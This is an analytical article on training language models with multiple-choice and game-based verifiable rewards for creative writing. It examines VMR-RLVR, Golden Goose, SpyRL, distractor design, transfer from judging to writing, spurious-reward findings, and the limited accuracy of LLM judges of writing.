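$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q,\, z)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

where $q$ is the prompt with its two options, $z$ is the reasoning and $y$ is the letter. $R(y)$ is the reward of 1 or 0, so $J$ is simply the probability that the policy picks the favourite.

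The policy answers each question 16 times, and GRPO compares the results. If 12 of the 16 attempts pick the chosen lighthouse poem, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The advantage applies to the reasoning as well as the letter. An attempt that picks the right poem for its length gets the same +0.58 as one that picks it for its imagery.

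Zhang and colleagues built about 20,000 questions from three public datasets, after removing those that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time. They kept questions that it always got wrong. A model guessing between two options would be wrong 16 times in a row only once in 65,536 tries, so a score of zero means that the model consistently disagrees with the annotator, who may be wrong. On a hard mathematics problem, the same score usually means that the model can't solve it. Questions that the model always gets wrong also have no effect on training until some attempt matches the label, because the advantages are zero when every attempt in a group gets the same reward.

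### Answers that shrank

When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on these questions alone, its answers became much shorter, probably because the questions require only a letter and nothing in the reward favours a full-length story.

To remedy this, they added ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes complete answers and a learned reward model scores them. This part of the training uses a 5% sample of prompts and has a weight of 0.1. VMR-RLVR therefore still needs a reward model. An earlier version of the paper, *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks* (2025), describes a much larger share of ordinary reinforcement learning, with multiple-choice questions and ordinary prompts in equal proportion.

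### Where the 3.29 points come from

The main comparison, on seven benchmarks, is between VMR-RLVR and training with the reward model alone. With a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, VMR-RLVR averaged 40.76 and the reward model alone averaged 37.47. The gain was 2.30 points with an 8-billion-parameter model (the paper's introduction gives 2.6) and only 0.50 with a model that doesn't reason first.

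The 3.29-point gain on the 14-billion-parameter model is very uneven:

| Benchmark | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | +10.63 | 46% |
| Creative Writing v3 | +6.13 | 27% |
| The other five together | +6.27 | 27% |

Leaving out AlpacaEval would reduce the average gain to 2.07, but the non-reasoning model's AlpacaEval score fell from 48.30 to 45.47. The gain on Creative Writing v3 is also hard to rely on, because it was 1.41 in the earlier version of the paper.

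The average mixes scales. MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, is scored out of 10, while AlpacaEval reports a percentage. The rise on MT-Bench from 7.88 to 8.43 therefore counts as only 0.55 points, though it covers more than 5% of the scale. If MT-Bench were scored out of 100, the average gain would be about 4.0, and AlpacaEval would account for 38% of it.

Some of the gain also comes from the prompts. The multiple-choice policy was trained on prompts that the main baseline did not have, so Zhang and colleagues used the reward model to train a control on the same prompts. VMR-RLVR beat this control by only 1.75 points. On these figures, nearly half of the gain does not come from the multiple-choice format.

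Longer answers don't seem to explain the rest. In the earlier version, AlpacaEval answers averaged 329 words with VMR-RLVR and 326 with the reward model alone. That version also includes three instruction-following tests scored by a program, so a judge's taste can't affect the results. VMR-RLVR led on all three, by 0.86 to 1.66 points. I would put more weight on those small gains than on the large one on AlpacaEval.

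### Hiding a step of a textbook

A program can also store text removed from a passage, rather than a preference, as the right option. In *Golden Goose* (2026), by Lu, Acuna and colleagues at NVIDIA, the policy must find the removed text among several options. GPT-5 replaces several consecutive reasoning steps with a blank and writes *distractors*, wrong options that resemble the removed steps in style and length.

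One of the paper's examples is a textbook's account of what happens when ammonia solution meets copper sulfate. The hidden line is the equation for ammonia reacting with water to form ammonium and hydroxide ions. The distractors are similar equations with the wrong products. The policy is given the rest of the explanation and has to choose the equation that belongs in the gap.

This produced more than 700,000 tasks from material that RLVR usually leaves out because no program can check the answers. The material includes proofs from a mathematics forum, coding problems without test cases, and textbook questions that need long explanations.

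The number of options strongly affected how hard the tasks were. Lu and colleagues tried the mathematics tasks on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning. With three options, most tasks were too easy, because the model looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing steps. With nine, it was right on some attempts and wrong on others for over 70% of tasks, which is the mix GRPO needs. With no options, it failed every attempt on more than 83% of tasks, largely because it solved the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap as asked.

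The same model had all but stopped improving after 20,000 GPU-hours of training. Lu and colleagues then trained it for another 1,100 hours, with and without the new tasks:

| Subject | Old data only | With the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.63 | +2.71 |
| Coding | +0.95 | +2.12 |
| Science | +0.13 | +3.48 |

Most of the tests were not multiple-choice, so what the model learned carried over to other formats. The evidence for transfer is weaker in cybersecurity. Training on tasks built from web pages raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on three tests from 74.55 to 78.99, but more than three-quarters of that rise came from CTI-MCQ, a multiple-choice test.

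Golden Goose works best when the hidden passage is factually right and the distractors are factually wrong, as in a textbook passage on how ammonia reacts with water. A program could also hide the third stanza of a poem about a lighthouse and offer it alongside eight distractors, but one of the distractors might suit the poem better than the original, and the policy would get no reward for choosing it.

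### Finding the spy

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, keep the policy writing and turn the multiple-choice question into one about the writers. Their method, SpyRL, borrows from a party game in which the players try to work out which of them has been given different information:

1. A program picks one of five players at random as the spy and records the choice.
2. The other four players get the full input. The spy gets a copy with one continuous stretch, 20% of the text, blanked out.
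3. All five write a story or summary.
4. Each player reads all five texts and votes for the one that it thinks the spy wrote.

A vote earns 1 if it names the recorded spy and 0 otherwise. The reward for writing depends on how many votes a text attracts. If the spy gets $m_s$ votes, writer $j$ gets $m_j$, and the four ordinary writers average $\bar{m}$, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_s - \bar{m}), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_s - \bar{m}) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar{m})$$

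where $\beta$ sets how much is at stake between the spy and the others, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for looking more suspicious than the other ordinary writers. With both set to 1, a round might go like this:

| Player | Votes received | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −2.5 |
| Writers 1 and 2 | 1 each | +0.125 each |
| Writers 3 and 4 | 0 | +1.125 each |

The rewards always add up to zero. Before using them, the program subtracts the typical reward for each role, so that the policy isn't penalized just for being the spy. In a mathematics version of the game, leaving out this step made the model worse than it was before training.

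Wang and colleagues call the rewards "self-verifiable", but this is true only of the rewards for votes, which can be checked against the spy's actual identity. In their pseudocode, they describe the writing rewards as "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors". A text's reward still depends on a model's verdicts, as it does with a pairwise judge.

SpyRL changes how the judge learns. The judge trains on a record of who had the full input, so it needs no annotators and can't pick up their preferences. But a story can be bad for reasons other than missing information. A dull story that mentions every detail of the prompt might attract no votes.

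In practice, texts that get more votes do seem to be worse. Over 100 games for each task, GPT-4o ranked them lower on average. Ten doctoral students who ranked stories for 400 prompts also placed SpyRL's above those of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model 80% of the time on one benchmark and 85% on the other.

A harder test compares SpyRL with policies trained on an outside judge's rubric scores. With GPT-4o evaluating the stories, SpyRL won 59.3% and 56.2% of comparisons on the two benchmarks when the training judge was a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 48.9% and 48.2% when it was GPT-4o. The second result is close to a draw, even though GPT-4o may well favour the policy it helped to train. Using GPT-4o as the training judge cost about $900.

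It's less clear that the spy is the reason. Removing the spy from the game lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 79.5% to 71.6%, but Wang and colleagues report no such test for stories.

### The right letter for the wrong reason

A short list of options makes it easier to be right by accident. Guessing among $N$ options earns the reward $1/N$ of the time, which is half the time in VMR-RLVR and a ninth of the time in Golden Goose. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, add a second route, which is to eliminate options that are obviously wrong. They model the chance that flawed reasoning still ends in the right letter as

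$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{N}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in SpyRL). The term $s$ is how strongly the policy favors the right option despite its flawed reasoning, and it is large when the distractors are weak.

For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.7, flawed reasoning succeeds 60% of the time with two options. Either increasing the number of options to ten or keeping two but using a more tempting distractor that lowers $s$ to 0.3 reduces this to 40%.

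Elimination is probably more damaging than guessing. GRPO reinforces reasoning when it precedes a lucky guess and penalizes the same reasoning when the guess is unlucky, so over many attempts the effects mostly cancel. But a shortcut for eliminating options gets reinforced if it works more often than not. In preference data the obvious shortcut is length, because chosen answers tend to be longer. Zhang and colleagues shuffle the options, which removes any clue from their position but not from their length.

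To measure the effect of distractors, Guo and colleagues took exam questions with ten options and cut them down to two, the right answer and one distractor. They judged a distractor's strength by how often a model chose it when it got the question wrong. After training, they tested the models on ten-option questions:

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.4% | 39.9% |
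| Two options, random distractor | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

(For the strongest and weakest distractors, the table shows results when each model rated the distractors for itself.)

In Guo and colleagues' table, weak distractors do real harm in two-option training, but the strongest distractor is less than a point better than one picked at random, and ten options are better still. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that strong distractors make training effective even with two options. Part of the advantage of ten options may be familiarity, since the models generally did best on tests with the same number of options as their training questions.

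Models trained with weak distractors also wrote shorter outputs and soon got many questions right on every attempt, which suggests they were skipping the reasoning. In the earlier version of the VMR-RLVR paper, the policy trained with VMR-RLVR used 28% fewer words of thinking on AlpacaEval than the policy trained with the reward model alone. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as more efficient reasoning, and they may be right, but easy options can also shorten a model's reasoning.

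Adding options or using stronger distractors reduces how often a model is rewarded for a correct answer with flawed reasoning. Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 look for responses with the right letter but flawed reasoning, and people then checked its findings. Such responses fell from 24.1% of the sample to 9.5% when the number of options rose from two to ten. In a separate set of medical questions, they fell from 26.0% to 11.0% when stronger distractors replaced weak ones.

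### Better options, or none

Guo and colleagues turned this into a method for repairing questions. A language model proposes a new distractor, and the program swaps it for the weakest existing one if the model in training falls for it more often. After seven rounds, they trained on the repaired questions and compared the results with two alternatives, averaging accuracy over five medical tests:

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
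|---|---|---|
| Original options | 49.5% | 40.9% |
| No options (best of three conversions) | 50.9% | 40.9% |
| Repaired options | 51.9% | 42.6% |

A search for tempting wrong answers can turn up correct ones. For 222 of 5,000 questions, the process generated at least one distractor that meant the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". A separate check removed these.

No such check exists for preference pairs. The strongest distractor for a good poem is another poem that is almost as good, but annotators' labels are least reliable on those pairs. When the difference in quality is obvious, the model can more easily pick the right answer by a shortcut. VMR-RLVR therefore faces a trade-off between reliable labels and resistance to shortcuts, which medical questions mostly avoid.

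Other teams remove the options. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model for images and text on science and mathematics problems. The developers removed the options from multiple-choice problems to prevent guessing. They then sampled 16 answers to each problem and discarded problems for which the model got none right or more than 75% right. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they discarded problems with a score of zero, partly because the stored answer might be wrong.

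Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found that training models that answer questions about images on multiple-choice questions improved their multiple-choice scores but made their open answers worse. When they rewrote 20,000 questions in open form and trained on those instead, accuracy on open questions was about six points higher, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. They also found that providing answer options can inflate a benchmark score by up to 20 points.

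Part of that inflation must come from information in the options. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that models answering questions about videos also scored higher on every dataset when given options. Matching each open answer to the closest option closed only part of the gap, so strict marking of open answers can't explain the whole gap.

These results seem to contradict the medical ones, where repairing the options worked better than removing them. The tests may explain the difference. Only one of the five medical tests, PubMedQA, asks for short answers instead of a choice. On that test, the Llama model did slightly better after training without options (78.8% against 77.6%), but the Qwen model did not.

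Removing the options can't be the remedy for stories and poems. "Which settlement ended the Thirty Years' War?" has the same answer with or without a list of options. But removing the two poems from a VMR-RLVR question leaves only a request for a poem about a lighthouse, with no stored answer to check the new poem against.

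## Why would learning to choose make a model better at producing?

In its multiple-choice questions, VMR-RLVR rewards the policy only for choosing between two poems that it didn't write. Yet the trained policy also scored higher on benchmarks that require it to write stories and give advice.

A connection is possible because one set of weights does both jobs. Before giving its letter, the policy might write that one lighthouse poem states its sadness while the other shows rust on the lamp. If the letter is right, GRPO makes that reasoning more probable. The same weights produce the policy's plans when it writes a poem of its own, so the change may carry over. There are at least four ways to explain the higher scores:

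- **Shared knowledge of quality.** The policy learns what readers prefer and uses this when it writes.
- **Better reasoning habits.** It learns to weigh alternatives and reread the request, whatever its taste.
- **A general effect of reinforcement learning.** Training makes useful behaviour that the model already had more frequent, even if the rewards carry little information.
- **Ordinary reward-model training.** The improvement comes from the small part of VMR-RLVR in which the policy does write answers and a reward model scores them.

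### A thousand ordinary prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the preference pairs alone could explain the gain. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, a method from 2023 that needs no reward model and no new answers from the policy. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using the loss

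$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen answer to prompt $x$, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a new kind of score, which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. If the chosen poem has become twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, then with β at 1 the formula gives the chosen poem an 80% chance of winning.

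DPO scored 33.77, while VMR-RLVR scored 40.76. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning the preferences is not enough. They attribute the difference to "reasoning by contrast", which the policy learns from its own attempts, whereas DPO imitates text from other sources. But the DPO run also lacked the reward-model component, so the two runs differed in more than the training method.

Their other results suggest that this component matters a great deal. It covered only about 1,000 prompts, and they tried two sources for them. One was the set of prompts behind the multiple-choice questions, and the other was a separate, more varied collection:

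| Training | Prompts scored by the reward model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32.66 |
| DPO | None | 33.77 |
| Reward model alone | All the multiple-choice prompts | 33.85 |
| Multiple choice and reward model | 5% of the multiple-choice prompts | 35.60 |
| Reward model alone | All the varied prompts | 37.47 |
| Multiple choice and reward model | 5% of the varied prompts | 40.76 |

The two multiple-choice runs used the same questions and differed only in the thousand or so prompts on which the policy wrote full answers. Using more varied prompts raised the average by 5.16 points, more than VMR-RLVR's 3.29-point lead over the reward model alone. With the less varied prompts, VMR-RLVR's lead over DPO falls from 6.99 points to 1.83.

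The multiple-choice questions may still have helped. The run with 5% of the varied prompts beat the run with all of them. The questions could have made up for the missing 95%, or a small amount of reward-model training could simply be better than a large amount. Training with the reward model on all the multiple-choice prompts lowered the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 72.58 to 67.28, so the large amount did some damage. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run with the 5% component alone. They say that training on the questions alone brought a substantial improvement in preliminary experiments, which would be direct evidence of transfer, but they give no scores.

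They also argue that the method needs a model that already reasons before it answers, because the method's lead over reward-model training was much smaller on a model that doesn't. That would fit the idea of better reasoning habits. But the method improved the non-reasoning model by 3.03 points over its starting point, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model by only 2.34. The lead was smaller on the non-reasoning model because ordinary reward-model training also worked well there.

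### Learning to judge answers about pictures

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the ordinary component in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*. They trained Qwen-2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text, on about 40,000 preference judgments. Each example contains an image, a question and two responses from other models, and the model being trained picks the better response or calls a tie. It gets 90% of the reward for matching the stored preference and the rest for following the required format.

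The model's average score rose from 54.28 to 57.38, a gain of 3.1 points (the paper reports the relative increase, 5.7%). The average includes two tests of judging, but the gain is still about 3 points without them. On the remaining tests, the model scored 56.41, about level with the 56.72 scored by a model trained directly on 70,000 problems. So a model can get better at answering when it is trained only to choose.

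To find out why, the researchers ran two controls. In one, they told the untrained model to think before answering. In the other, they trained it with the same method and prompts but rewarded only the format:

| Type of test | Untrained | Untrained, told to think | Format reward only | Preference judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Reasoning about images | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
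| Charts | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Video | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Judging responses | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 |

The format reward produced nearly half of the gain on reasoning and video, and on video an instruction to think was enough to produce most of that share. It produced none of the gain on general questions and charts, so the model seems to have learned something from the preference labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that it learned to look more carefully, because a judge has to notice when a response describes something that isn't in the picture.

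The format control is weaker than it looks, though, because once every attempt in a group follows the format, GRPO gets no more training signal from the format reward. Preference rewards keep varying for much longer, so the two models may have received very different amounts of effective training. A run with shuffled preference labels would have been a closer match.

Supervised training on the same 40,000 pairs, with explanations written by GPT, gave an average of 53.56, slightly below the untrained model's. As with DPO, learning from text the model hadn't written was much less effective than reinforcing its own reasoning. During training, judging and answering improved together for about 200 steps, but answering peaked near step 350 and then declined. The early rise is consistent with the two abilities drawing on shared knowledge, but any two abilities that improve with training would show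 the same pattern.

Most of these tests have checkable answers. In one example, a chart lists the highest-grossing films in North America in 2018, and the question is whether *Avengers: Infinity War* came first. It came second, with about $679 million to *Black Panther*'s $700 million. A judge that learns to read the chart before accepting an answer has learned most of what it needs to answer correctly. Results on such tests are therefore little evidence about whether a model that learns to judge poems also learns to write them.

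### When judging includes solving

Mathematics has the same advantage, and there the transfer is surprisingly strong. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to train Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. One group of models was rewarded for solving problems. The other group also wrote solutions, but was rewarded only for correctly judging whether each one was right. Half the solutions in every training batch were correct, so a model that always gave the same verdict would be right only half the time.

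| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Tokens per problem, solver | Tokens per problem, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge did about as well, on average across six mathematics tests, as those trained to solve, and they used fewer tokens. They also did better than the others at continuing a solution after researchers had inserted errors into it. The reasoning-habits explanation is persuasive for this second result, since a model that can spot a wrong step while judging can also spot one in its own work.

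But the solver was sometimes easy to match. A separate test of the smallest model generated 32 answers to each problem and scored the most common one. On one benchmark, the untrained model scored 52.2%, the solver 54.2% and the judge 55.2%, so neither kind of training had helped much.

Training a model to solve problems improved its judging less reliably than the reverse. It lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy as a judge from 59.8% to 55.2%, although the largest model improved. Wang and colleagues saw a similar drop with images, where the model trained directly on problems scored 57.2 on judging, below the untrained model's 61.3.

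Checking whether 17 × 24 is 408 probably means doing the multiplication, so practice at judging arithmetic is also practice at arithmetic. Choosing the better of two lighthouse poems doesn't require writing one, so it may teach the policy which images are clichés but gives it no practice at finding fresh ones. The solutions also came from the policy itself, so it learned to recognise its own mistakes, while VMR-RLVR's pairs come from existing datasets and may contain faults the policy rarely makes.

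Judging doesn't automatically improve writing, even when the judge writes out advice. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to criticise answers so that another model could revise them. Some critics were rewarded for critiques that a judge preferred, and others for critiques that led to better revisions. With a 7-billion-parameter critic, GPT-4's average preference for the revised answers over the originals was 70.8% before training, 72.3% with the first reward and 81.1% with the second. Across five critics, the first reward changed this figure by between −2.9 and +10.2 points, and the second did better every time. The critic and the writer were separate models, so this doesn't test transfer within one set of weights, but it does show that a critique can appeal to a judge without being much use to a writer.

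### Models that write better than they judge

If writing and judging draw on the same knowledge, we might expect a model that does one well to do the other well. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models twice, once by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a baseline's and once by how closely their judgments matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.97 on a set of difficult, mostly technical requests and 0.84 on a more open-ended set (1 would mean identical rankings).

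These figures leave out the hardest comparisons. The researchers removed more than half of the pairs because GPT-4o changed its verdict when they swapped the order. The correlation also doesn't show that training one ability improves the other. A larger model with better training data will usually write and judge better, even if the two abilities develop separately.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models, unlike people, can generate impressive work without an equal ability to understand it. Experiments with text and images supported this, though the results varied by task. If that holds for stories, a model may write well without being able to explain what makes a story good, and improving its explanations might not affect its writing.

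Other work finds the opposite gap, in which checking is easier than producing. This is often compared to human memory, where recognising a name is easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that the gap is robust for factual knowledge, but only within a particular range of exposure to the data.

Training transfers if improving one ability also improves the other. Neither gap shows whether this happens, because each compares the two abilities at a single moment. Chen, Wang and colleagues' smallest model judged mathematics poorly before training, with 46% accuracy on another model's solutions, yet learning to judge still helped it solve problems. The paradox does weaken the argument that transfer must happen because writing and judging are the same skill.

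### Gains from a coin toss

The gains from random rewards mentioned earlier are a more serious problem for the first two explanations. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with random rewards. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. An early version of the abstract also reports gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 from rewarding only the format.

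The proposed explanation is GRPO's clipping rule. With a typical setting, an update gains nothing from raising a word's probability by more than 20% of its previous value. A word with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many random rewards, this favours whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, without running it, and this seems to help. The share of its answers that included code rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this tendency, often gained nothing.

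Other researchers have challenged nearly every part of this account:

- **The test may have leaked.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the Qwen gains but attributes them to test problems in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model, according to a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the random rewards switch the model towards retrieving stored answers.
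- **The starting score may be too low.** Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the baselines in several such papers, including this one, don't match official or standardised evaluations. Some of the improvement could then be a recovery from an unsuitable prompt.
- **Clipping may not be the cause.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards often helped the same Qwen model with clipping switched off, and that performance could fall with it on. They argue that models which already get most answers right benefit more, because random rewards then do less damage to correct reasoning.

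Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. They also report that another Qwen model learned well when 40% of its training questions had flipped rewards (72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with none flipped) but learned nothing at 50%, when the rewards carried no information. Random rewards evidently don't always help Qwen models.

Still, the finding matters for VMR-RLVR. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and two Qwen models. Chen, Li and colleagues also tried random rewards on the DeepSeek model, and its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, though without clipping the training soon collapsed. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained only Qwen models to judge mathematics. Wang and colleagues' main image model is also a Qwen model, although they report gains on a Llama model too.

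Some of the improvement that people credit to labels may come from the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes giving a model strings of random tokens and rewarding its outputs by coin toss. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem changed the results sharply. The instruction draws out useful behaviour, and some of the random updates reinforce it. VMR-RLVR prompts the policy to act as an expert evaluator and compare two responses. Practising this comparison might strengthen careful reading even if the stored answer letters were arbitrary. Nobody has shown that this happens with writing, and the evidence from random rewards is almost entirely about mathematics.

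### Runs that would separate the explanations

Two further training runs would narrow things down considerably. One would keep VMR-RLVR as it is but shuffle the stored letters, so that the recorded favourite is right half the time. (Reversing every letter would be a bad control, because reversed labels still carry all the information and would teach the policy to prefer the rejected answers.) The other would drop the multiple-choice questions and train on the 5% component alone. The explanations predict different results:

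| Main source of the gain | With shuffled letters | With the 5% component alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge of quality | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Better reasoning habits | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| A general effect of reinforcement learning | Remains | Shrinks, because there is less training |
| Ordinary reward-model training | Remains | Remains |

More than one explanation may be partly right, in which case the sizes of the changes would matter. Each of Zhang and colleagues' experiments took about 12 hours on 32 GPUs, so both runs would need fewer than 800 GPU-hours in total.

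Neither run would separate the effect of knowing what makes a story good from the effect of reasoning habits. To do that, researchers could train a policy to choose between right and wrong mathematics solutions and then test whether its stories improve. Better stories would point to habits, since the training would contain no information about literary taste. In Yin and colleagues' work, training on mathematics also improved a model's chat responses, which hints at such an effect, but their policy wrote solutions instead of judging them.

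People would also need to read the results, because language models grade most of the open-ended benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. Readers could compare stories of similar length from the full method and from each control, without knowing which is which. If they really preferred one policy's stories 60% of the time, about 200 verdicts, excluding ties, would usually be enough to detect that preference.

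## How far can the judge's verdicts be trusted?

Judges that do well on standard tests can be only slightly better than chance at judging writing. Jia and colleagues' pairwise judge picked the right answer 87.4% of the time on RewardBench, a standard benchmark on which many of the wrong answers contain a factual error, contain unsafe content or ignore an instruction. On the team's own writing pairs, it scored only 57.5% and 54.8%, where guessing would score 50%. Two leading scalar models also dropped, from about 95% on RewardBench to between 54% and 57% on writing.

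### When both answers are competent

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark built to test judges on style alone. Twenty language models answered writing prompts in English and Chinese, and a filter removed answers with factual errors, bad grammar or other plain faults. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish). The benchmark consists of the 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators preferred the same answer, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths weren't too far apart.

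| Type of judge | Models tested | Mean accuracy | Range, by model and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| General language models | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |
| Reward models that reason in writing | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3% to 81.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 81.8% as the accuracy of the third type, but that is the English score of a single model. The other two reasoning models averaged about 58%, below the best scalar model's English score. Reasoning didn't make the general models accurate either. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. A score of 42% on 600 Chinese pairs is too low for random guessing, so o3's choices probably differ from the annotators' in a fairly consistent way.

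Accuracy also varies widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts, and one scalar model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Ying and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle, genre-specific rules of thumb. Small samples explain some of the variation. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably only 11 pairs, and 18.2% would mean two correct out of 11. Small samples are less likely to explain the low scores on English scripts, because 13 of the 14 general models scored below 50% there.

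Newer models do only a little better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tried eight judges, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, on a sample of the same benchmark. The judges averaged 57.7% without written criteria and 57.8% with them. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may judge better.

### How well could a judge do?

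When people disagree, no judge can match every label, but a judge can match a labeller more often than labellers match each other. The labellers who trained OpenAI's early assistant agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each of them gives the majority's view with probability $q$, independently of the others, two of them agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.726 when $q$ is about 0.84. A judge that always gave the majority's view would then match a single labeller about 84% of the time, so a judge at 73% could still improve.

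Published figures for agreement between annotators can also be too high to use as a ceiling. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But NVIDIA calculated this after keeping only the three most similar annotations for each sample and dropping samples where even those three differed widely.

The rule for WritingPreferenceBench is weaker than it sounds, since two of any three votes must agree unless somebody calls a tie. Still, one model predicted 81.8% of the English labels, so they can't be mostly noise. (Length may have given it some help. The chosen English answers vary in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.)

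A second benchmark, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), uses 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a prompt. In each pair, the story with clearly more upvotes counts as the better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. Models trained on 43,827 other pairs from the forum reached 78%, whether they scored the stories or named the winner.

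Having the trained LitBench judge write out its reasons first lowered its accuracy to 72%. It had learned to reason by imitating explanations written by GPT-4.1, whereas the reasoning model that succeeded on WritingPreferenceBench was trained with reinforcement learning, which may explain their different results. Xu and colleagues saw a similar drop on reasoning questions, where fine-tuning their starting judge on a larger model's critiques lowered its score from 49.1% to 42.9%.

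The 78% accuracy did not carry over to other kinds of writing. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their best scoring model picked the best and worst of each 64. Online readers preferred the story it ranked first to the one it ranked last only 56.4% of the time. On five other writing benchmarks, the scoring model's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%. Training a policy is more like these tests than the Reddit test, because the judge has to rank many stories written by the same model.

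### What a 57.5% judge does to the reward

Suppose a poem is truly better than a share $w$ of the other poems in its group, and the judge picks the better of any two with probability $p$. The poem wins a comparison if it is better and the judge is right, or if it is worse and the judge is wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{win rate}] = pw + (1-p)(1-w) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,w$$

The expected gap between any two poems therefore shrinks by a factor of $2p-1$:

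| Judge's accuracy | $2p-1$ | Best poem's expected win rate | Worst poem's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 64.7% (Jia and colleagues' scalar model, creative writing) | 0.29 | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| 57.5% (their pairwise judge, creative writing) | 0.15 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 54.8% (their pairwise judge, everyday writing) | 0.10 | 54.8% | 45.2% |

In a single group, chance easily outweighs a gap this small. If a judge with 57.5% accuracy compares every pair of eight poems once, the best poem gets more wins than the worst in only 61% of groups, the same number in 17% and fewer in 22%. GRPO's normalisation then magnifies the judge's errors along with real differences in quality.

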